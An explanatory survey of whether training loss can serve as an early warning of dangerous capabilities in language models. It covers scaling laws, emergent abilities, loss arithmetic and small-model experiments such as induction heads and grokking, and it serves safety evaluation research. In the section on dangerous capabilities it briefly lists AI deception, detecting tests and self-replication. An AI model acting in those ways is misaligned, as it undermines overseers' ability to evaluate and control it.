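# Training loss as a warning sign of dangerous AI capabilities

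## What training loss measures and what a warning sign would have to do

Training loss measures how badly a machine-learning model predicts the data it is learning from. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers compute the loss at every step because training requires it, and they watch it fall over weeks or months. This gives them a continuous record of the model's progress with little extra work. Some people concerned with AI safety have hoped that a sudden drop in loss, or the level it has reached, would be a sign that a model is gaining an ability that could do severe harm.

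### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare training to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after every mistake. In training, each correction changes the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, so that the right token gets a higher probability next time.

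Training loss is the average penalty for a model's guesses at the next token, taken over many tokens. The penalty for each guess, called the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01.

The invented probabilities below are for a model that has read "Paris" in the sentence "Paris is in France." The model learned one fact between the earlier and later points in training.

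| Next token | Earlier probability | Penalty (nats) | Later probability | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| France | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 2.07 | | 1.10 |

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy. Here it falls from about 8 to about 3. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

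Neither number means much unless the reader knows which text and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it was measured with. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with very different tokenizers. The choice of text matters as much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of one model, Chinchilla, on 19 kinds of text in bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. The loss was 0.337 on computer code and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems.

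Validation loss is the same average on text that developers keep out of training. Training loss falls below it when a model memorises its training data, because memorised text becomes easier to predict and new text does not. A model trained on each passage only once has little chance to memorise it, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat smoothed training loss in that case as an unbiased estimate of loss on new text. Their data met this condition only roughly, because Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

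All of this describes pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text drawn largely from the web. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on examples of requests and good answers. In preference alignment, they give the model pairs of answers and train it to produce the one that people (or another model) chose. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics, where the training signal is whether the model's answer is correct. A pre-training loss of 2.0 and a fine-tuning loss of 2.0 are measured on different texts, and reinforcement learning optimises something other than next-token prediction. The pre-training curve therefore doesn't naturally continue into the later stages.

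### The usual shape of the curve

A loss curve plots loss against training steps or tokens. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would start at about 10.8 nats, the natural logarithm of 50,000. The loss then falls steeply and flattens out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted the later part of the curve with a power law that breaks down very early in training. Under this law, each doubling of training steps cuts the loss that more training could still remove by the same fraction.

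Real loss curves are also jagged because some batches of text are harder than others, so researchers usually smooth the curves before interpreting them. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, as a run proceeds. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would have if the schedule had been set to end there. Part of a late fall in loss can therefore come from the schedule, and a mid-run measurement understates how well the model could predict text if its developers lowered the learning rate and finished the run at that point.

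For the loss at the end of a run there is a well-known formula, the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

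For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it predicts about 1.99. The gap is only 0.05 to 0.06 nats, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher. Late in the curve, a difference in loss that looks negligible on a plot can accompany a substantial difference in ability.

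The formula is still in use. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely used form of scaling law, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants. An alarm for sudden changes in loss needs a baseline, and a scaling law is the best available statement of what developers expected. However, the formula predicts a run's final loss but not how the loss changes during the run. Fitting it well also takes many training runs. With only 4 training configurations tried at each model size, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in small models, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

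### Dangerous capabilities and emergent abilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The abilities it lists include cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and manipulation, as well as a model detecting whether it is being tested and spreading copies of itself. Direct tests for these abilities, called capability evaluations, have since become standard. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes them as central to understanding catastrophic risk.

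Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model might be able to write working attack code but reliably refuse to. They recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Pre-training loss could only be evidence about what a model can do, because it measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, regardless of what that text recommends. Later stages of training then change which answers the model tends to give.

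For a single answer, loss and ability are directly linked. If a model's total cross-entropy on an answer y, given a question x, is ℓ, then the probability that it produces exactly that answer is e^(−ℓ). In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain why this identity does not carry over to pre-training loss. Pre-training loss averages over every token in every document, and documents differ in difficulty. Also, if nothing like the question appeared in training, the model has to generalise, and how well it does so can depend on other things, such as its size.

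What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a case of an ability that no one had noticed. The model's weights had not changed, so its training loss could not have changed either. Developers therefore cannot use training loss to detect abilities that users later find through better prompting.

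An emergent ability is one on which weaker models perform at chance level and stronger models perform above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines "weaker" by scale, meaning the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. In one of its examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, while overall loss on test text declined smoothly.

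Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that they come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that most of them become gradual improvements when answers get partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this view. On six tasks, the model's cross-entropy on the correct answer improved with scale while its accuracy was still near chance. But Du and colleagues still found thresholds when they used smoother scores, and Berti and colleagues describe a newer result, by Zhao and colleagues in 2026, that complicates both positions. Near the scale at which an ability appears, training runs that differ only in their random starting points fall into two clusters, successes and failures, and the probability of success changes smoothly with scale. If that holds for large models, a developer could not be sure from one run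 whether the next would have the ability.

Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition is convenient for anyone who wants to use loss as a gauge, but it assumes that loss ranks models by ability, which needs to be tested separately. The evidence for emergence by scale also comes from comparing separate models, so a jump between a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter one does not show that either model gained the ability suddenly during training.

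### Three claims about loss

The hope that loss can serve as a warning combines three claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

1. A sudden drop in loss during a training run marks the arrival of a new ability.
2. The level of loss tells developers what a model can do.
3. Loss can tell developers when to run capability evaluations.

A 2023 proposal to suspend training whenever loss falls suddenly assumes that a sudden drop within a single run signals a new ability. But an ability might appear without a visible drop, and a drop might have an ordinary cause.

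The claim about levels concerns comparisons between models, so it could be true even if every loss curve were perfectly smooth. Lourie and colleagues call it "perplexity-capability correspondence" and limit it to models that share the same pre-training data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the more ambitious possibility of scaling laws for dangerous capabilities themselves, which would let developers use data, algorithm and computing power to predict what a model would be able to do before training it.

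The weakest claim is that training loss can help schedule evaluations. For this, loss doesn't have to show what a model has learned, only that the model has changed enough to be worth testing again. Shevlane and colleagues suggested running evaluations at regular intervals during training, so loss is useful for scheduling only if it leads to better-timed evaluations than fixed intervals would.

### What a useful alarm needs

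An alarm has to catch most of the events that matter and rarely go off at other times. The second requirement is hard to meet when those events are rare. Suppose that developers save 60 checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training), about as many as Du and colleagues would have had from their largest run, and that one dangerous ability appears between two of them. An alarm that catches the event nine times out of ten and goes off wrongly in 5% of the other intervals would produce about three false alarms per run, so roughly three alarms in four would be false. A developer can tolerate this if each alarm leads to an extra day of testing, but if each one halts a run that occupies an entire data centre, people will soon ignore the alarm or switch it off.

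A warning sign also has to come early enough to act on. Shevlane and colleagues list responses such as changing the training data or methods, or training a smaller model instead, and these do the most good before the ability exists. A drop in loss that coincides with the arrival of an ability gives no advance notice, although it may still come well before public release. That warning is less useful if the model can do harm before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and developers use their own models internally, which is why Shevlane and colleagues also suggest testing before internal use. Smoothing the loss curve adds further delay, because it takes a number of steps to tell a real drop from a run of easy text.

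Finally, the alarm should give some indication of which ability has appeared. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires different experts and safeguards than testing whether it can help with cyberattacks, and most of what a model learns in pre-training is harmless. Loss is a single average over all kinds of text, so a developer who knows only that it fell faster than predicted would have to run every available test, and might still not have one for the new ability.

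## What the arithmetic of averages lets a loss curve show

Training loss is an average over every token, so a new ability can lower it only in proportion to how often the ability helps with prediction. Text about making pathogens or attacking power grids is a tiny part of the web, so an ability that helps only with such text will barely lower the loss.

### How far a rare ability moves the average

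Suppose an ability matters for 1 token in 100,000, and a model that suddenly gains it gives the right token about 20 times as much probability as before in those cases. The model's loss on those tokens then falls by about 3 nats, so its average loss falls by 3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00003 nats.

Whether anyone could see this drop depends on the noise. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and each training batch contains 4 million tokens, the average loss of a batch has a standard error of 2.5 ÷ √4,000,000 = 0.00125 nats. This is roughly how far the batch average strays from the model's true average because the batch happened to contain easy or hard text, and it is about 40 times the size of the drop.

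Averaging over more batches reduces the noise, but slowly. If a developer compares n tokens from before the drop with n tokens from after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.5 × √(2/n). For a drop of size d to equal three standard errors, a common bar for telling a signal from noise, the developer needs

n = 2 × (3 × 2.5 / d)²

With d = 0.00003, that is 125 billion tokens before the drop and another 125 billion after it. The table gives the same calculation for more common abilities.

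| How often the ability matters | Fall in average loss (nats) | Tokens needed on each side | Batches of 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100 | 0.03 | 125,000 | less than 1 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.003 | 12.5 million | about 3 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.0003 | 1.25 billion | about 310 |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.00003 | 125 billion | about 31,000 |

An ability that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much text to detect. Even if the standard deviation were half as large and the gain twice as large, the rarest ability in the table would still need about 2,000 batches on each side. The formula treats tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict, so a real detector would need more text than these estimates.

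The model also keeps learning other things while the developer collects all this text. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues describes the final losses of separate runs, but as a rough guide it implies that halfway through training, the loss of a model like Chinchilla would fall by about 0.008 nats between one stretch of 125 billion tokens and the next. That is more than 250 times the drop the developer is looking for. To spot the drop, the developer would have to know to within about 0.00001 nats what the loss would have been without the new ability.

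Measuring every checkpoint on the same test set reduces the noise, because differences in difficulty between batches cancel out and only the change on each token remains. If the new ability were the only thing that had changed, about 900,000 tokens would be enough, because they would contain about nine places where the ability helps. In practice, the loss on most tokens moves a little between checkpoints. If it typically moves by 0.2 nats in either direction, the test set needs about 400 million tokens, which is large but feasible. However, a bigger test set doesn't remove the drift, because everything else the model learned between the two checkpoints lowers the same average.

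A developer could do better by measuring loss on text where the ability matters for 1 token in 100. This takes only 125,000 tokens on each side (first row of the table), a million times fewer. But to choose that text, the developer must know beforehand which ability to look for.

A skill's effect on the average loss depends on how often the skill helps with prediction, which can be much more often than its dangerous use comes up. A model that gets better at following long technical arguments will predict textbooks, court rulings and software manuals better, and an improvement that broad could visibly lower the average. But the drop would be hard to interpret as a warning, because almost all the text that the skill helps predict is harmless.

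### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

It is tempting to take a smooth loss curve as a sign that nothing sudden is happening. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a model could learn everything it knows in sudden steps and still produce a smooth curve. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
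2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which quanta help follows a power law. The kth quantum helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose also that each token depends on a single quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on all the others. Adding these up gives

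L(n) ≈ a + c × n^−α

where c is a constant that depends on a, b and α. This is a power law, like the ones that researchers fit to real models. It also implies that the nth quantum removes a fraction of about α/n of the loss that is still left to remove. With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured on language models, the thousandth quantum removes less than 0.01% of it. Every gain is sudden, but after the first few none of them is visible.

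This becomes a scaling law under the assumption that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters then holds twice as many quanta, and the removable loss falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Similarly, within a single training run, if a quantum that helps half as often takes twice as long to learn, the removable loss falls in proportion to S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps.

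They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of bits in which one part identified the subtask, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, with a different three for each subtask. They made some subtasks much more common than others. By their rule, the most common accounts for about a third of the inputs and the rarest for about 1 in 17,000. On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then fell quickly. These drops came at different times, roughly from the most common subtask to the rarest, and the average loss over all 500 declined smoothly as a power law.

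Even here, rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory predicts, so loss fell faster during training, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, an open family trained on the same data. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts, but for most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several quanta, but the theory is then hard to distinguish from the simpler view that models improve gradually. The researchers also didn't train each model from several random starting points, so they couldn't rule out that some of the sharp drops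 were noise.

Per-token losses show that well-predicted tokens contribute little to the average. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens. But the average came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats), to which the model gave a probability of 3% or less. A change in a training curve therefore largely reflects changes on tokens that the model predicts badly.

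Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on their artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4.

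*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes that skills come in discrete chunks, but reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In the Pythia runs, however, loss fell more slowly than the model predicts, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 instead of 0.077. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law for subtasks from first principles, which supports the third assumption. But in its model, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which undercuts the idea that each arrives suddenly.

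A model could be gaining abilities in thousands of small jumps or improving gradually at everything, and its average loss would follow the same smooth curve. Measurements inside real training runs suggest that at least some jumps occur. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found many that the average conceals.

If the quantization model is right, researchers could also get a warning without watching the loss curve. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will gain a skill by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. Researchers would have to make this estimate for each dangerous skill, and the forecast would be unreliable for skills that build on other skills, because the quantization model treats quanta as independent. Michaud and colleagues say that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend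 on others, might be more realistic.

### How a small fall in loss can make an answer usable

In the cases so far, the average has hidden a real jump in ability. But a model's success on a task can also jump while its predictions improve only gradually.

Suppose a task has a 50-token answer, and the model fails if it gets any token wrong. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.90, and errors on different tokens are independent, it produces the whole answer with probability 0.90^50, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 60%.

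| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a correct 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% |

When the probability of each correct token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, but the loss on those tokens falls by only 0.095 nats. If they make up 1 in 100,000 tokens of the training text, the average loss falls by about a millionth of a nat. By the formula above, a developer would need about 120 trillion tokens on each side of the comparison to detect that drop, more than 80 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

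*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) uses the same arithmetic to argue that many emergent abilities result from how researchers score them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing to correct them.

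Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the small models' accuracy had never been zero. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so a short test can make the ability look completely absent. When they generated more test questions, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the arithmetic predicts.

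For models that they couldn't query, the researchers looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks for language models. If emergent abilities came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable ways of scoring. In another researcher's hand-compiled list of claimed cases, they appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the correct option in a multiple-choice question has the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% therefore goes from no credit to full credit. On tasks where the LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice metric, the jump disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from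 the right answer.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved steadily as they grew. When the researchers instead counted how many images had a reconstruction error below a cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

This is strong evidence that some of the published jumps depended on the scoring, but it doesn't show that all of them did. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that emergent abilities cannot occur. They could not test several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including Gopher and Chinchilla, because those models were private. Du and colleagues found thresholds with smoother scores, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same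 point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

Whether a jump comes from the metric often doesn't matter for safety, because the all-or-nothing metric better measures the harm. Attack code with one wrong memory address usually fails, and so does a synthesis with one wrong step. Someone who wants to misuse a model gets little from an answer that is 90% correct if they can't find and fix the other 10%. When the success rate on such a task rises from 0.5% to 60%, the danger has increased sharply even if the model's probabilities changed gradually.

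Smooth underlying improvement does make the jump in success easier to forecast. A developer who saw the probability of correct tokens on the relevant task rise from 0.90 to 0.95 could work out that success was about to become common. They couldn't work this out from the overall training loss.

A model with a 0.5% success rate has an even chance of at least one success in about 138 independent tries. If an attacker can check each attempt automatically, as they often can with code, the model becomes useful to them long before it does well on a test that allows a single try.

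### Inferring ability from the distance to a floor

The level of loss might still be informative if there were a principled way to translate it into ability. The best-known attempt is the "Direct Approach" of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the fact that cross-entropy has two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the lowest possible loss, which the constant E in the scaling law is meant to estimate. The other, L − E, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

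The divergence, L − E, is the average evidence per token, in nats, that a human-written text gives an ideal judge that a human, not the model, wrote it. The judge knows the exact probability of every token under both hypotheses, starts at even odds, and updates after each token.

To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. For Chinchilla, the scaling law gives an L − E of about 0.25 nats per token, so the judge would need about nine tokens. Halving L − E doubles the number of tokens needed, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also points out.

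Human judges are much slower, because they miss most of the statistical evidence in a text. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing the evidence by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, a human expert would need about 450 tokens to recognise Chinchilla. For a model to pass as human over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, its loss would have to be within about 0.011 nats of the floor.

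They then assume that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is as capable as the expert, so a model whose scientific papers pass for real ones must be able to do what scientists do. From this they estimate how much computing power would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The assumption is plausible, but its converse doesn't hold, as they acknowledge. A model may be able to do a task long before its text is indistinguishable from what people write, because passing as human also requires copying people's habits, mistakes and digressions. Similarly, a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. The follow-up post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* therefore presents the result as an upper bound on how hard such a model is to train. By the same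 scaling law, getting from Chinchilla's loss to within 0.011 nats of the floor would take roughly 500 million times as much computing power, so an alarm set at that level would probably go off far too late.

The calculation's inputs are also uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu took the slowdown factor and the required length of text from estimates by Epoch staff. The middle 70% of those estimates ran from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. The resulting forecast gave some probability to amounts of computing power that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to add another model to correct for this. They proposed experiments to measure the slowdown factor and said that the method as a whole had not yet been tested.

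The floor, E, is another weak point. It comes from a curve fitted to one family of models on one collection of text, and it may be higher than the true entropy because those models could never have learned some of the patterns in the text. If the calculation depends on a gap of 0.011 nats, an error of 0.01 in the floor changes the answer by a factor of about two. L − E also describes the judge's progress only when humans wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the evidence per token depends on the divergence in the opposite direction, which training loss doesn't measure.

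The same averaging problem applies to dangerous abilities. If a model's overall loss is within 0.011 nats per token of the floor, its loss on a kind of text that makes up 1 token in 100,000 could still be up to 1,100 nats per token above the floor. The Direct Approach therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a model has learned a rare subject. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats per token on that text would require an overall loss within a millionth of a nat of the floor.

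### How well people predict the next token

A simpler idea is to compare a model's loss with a person's and worry when the two are equal. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured human loss. An earlier presentation had put people's perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected that comparison because the two figures came from different collections of text and, more seriously, because the human figure came from extrapolating a curve far beyond the models it had been fitted to.

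In the first experiment, 60 people read random web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

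The second experiment estimated human perplexity, because language models learn to assign probabilities to tokens rather than just guess the most likely one. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2-small, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate the probability that people gave to the real token. The estimated human perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

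The second result is less certain than the first. Some participants found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. Unfamiliar tokens were a problem in the first experiment too. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, although they couldn't tell how much of this was due to tokenization. The accuracy gap is still large enough that the overall finding is probably right.

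People write much better than GPT-2 did, yet they are much worse at predicting text than at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to give the right probability to every plausible one. Knowing an enormous number of facts, such as which rare names appear in which contexts, also helps in predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise cautions that models may beat people at prediction because they store more general knowledge, and adds that they could do so and still be bad at planning.

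An alarm set at human-level loss would therefore have gone off for GPT-2-small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that could not reliably write a coherent page. A high loss also doesn't rule out dangerous abilities, since people who have built weapons or broken into computer networks were presumably worse at predicting web text than a small language model.

The finding doesn't refute Barnett and Besiroglu, who measure a model's distance from the entropy of the text, not from human guesses. But it may be relevant to their slowdown factor. People who give poor probabilities to the next token are likely to miss much of the evidence that a model wrote a passage, and a model with a higher loss can pass as human when the judge is slower.

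## Experiments on sudden learning in small models

Researchers can train a small model quickly, save a checkpoint every few steps and study the weights in each one. They can then compare when an ability appeared with the loss curve. In two well-studied cases, the training loss dropped visibly as the ability appeared. In most of the others, the loss showed no sign of the new ability, either because it was already near zero or because it stayed flat while the network made progress.

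### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens and pass information from them to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type they call an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in a story and the model now reads "Durs", an induction head raises the probability of "leys". This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each token, and the second uses it to find what followed "Durs" last time. A standard transformer with only one layer therefore can't form induction heads.

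The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each gained from context. Their in-context learning score is a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. The score is negative because later tokens are easier to predict, and a larger gap means the model gains more from context. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the same period.

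The training loss had a small bump there, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. This was the only place where the curve stopped flattening out. Someone looking closely could have noticed the bump, although in a large model it comes only 1 to 2% of the way through training, when the loss is falling fast anyway.

Olsson and colleagues could not have told from the bump in the loss curve what the models had learned, so they compared predictions token by token. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

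This ability is visible in the average loss because text repeats itself so often. By the 500th token, the extra gain from context is about 0.25 nats, thousands of times larger than the 0.00003 nats calculated earlier for an ability that matters for 1 token in 100,000. Olsson and colleagues say that many behaviours of interest, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

They also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix information from a token with information from the one before it, which makes induction heads possible in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than they had without the change. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all of the in-context learning.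 For large models the evidence is only a correlation, sometimes based on just 15 checkpoints.

An alarm set to detect this bump would go off early in the training of nearly every language model. In-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict, but developers already know their models will acquire it.

### A drop in loss as BERT learns grammar

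BERT is an older language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the tokens. They did this from three random starting points, and each time the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

During this window, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. The researchers measured how often a head's attention picked out the right word in newspaper sentences annotated by linguists. This score rose sharply and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Later in the window, accuracy improved on BLiMP, a test in which the model must give a grammatical sentence a higher score than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The improvements were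 still abrupt when measured with continuous scores instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain the abruptness.

To test whether the specialised heads were necessary, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not learn the more complex grammar. Their loss curves still had a break at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to a different strategy for predicting words. Someone with only the loss curves would have seen a sudden improvement in both kinds of model and could not have told which was about to learn grammar.

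The attention score is more promising as a warning, because it rose before the ability did. But the method that Chen and colleagues used to date these changes only works in hindsight. For a measurement f and an interval Δ, it finds the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the difference between the slope just after t and the slope just before it, so the formula picks out the sharpest bend in the curve. Calculating it for a given step requires data from Δ steps later, and identifying the sharpest bend requires data from the whole run. The score is also a poor predictor of how good a model will be. Across runs with different random starting points, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of this attention pattern and the model's abilities.

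They also tried suppressing the pattern only at the start of training. Penalizing it for the first 3,000 steps improved the models for a while, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. Lifting the penalty during the break, at around 6,000 steps, gave the worst models. Changing how a model trains in the middle of a sudden drop may therefore damage it, which matters to anyone who plans to intervene when the loss falls.

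### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this with a two-layer transformer of about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). The network had to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out how the numbers were related from the equations alone.

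The network trained on half of the equations for division and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of those right. The validation loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000 and then fell.

Someone watching only the training loss would have missed the change, because that loss had fallen long before. The validation loss eventually showed the change, but it rose for most of the run. A rising validation loss normally means that a model is overfitting, so many developers would have stopped the run.

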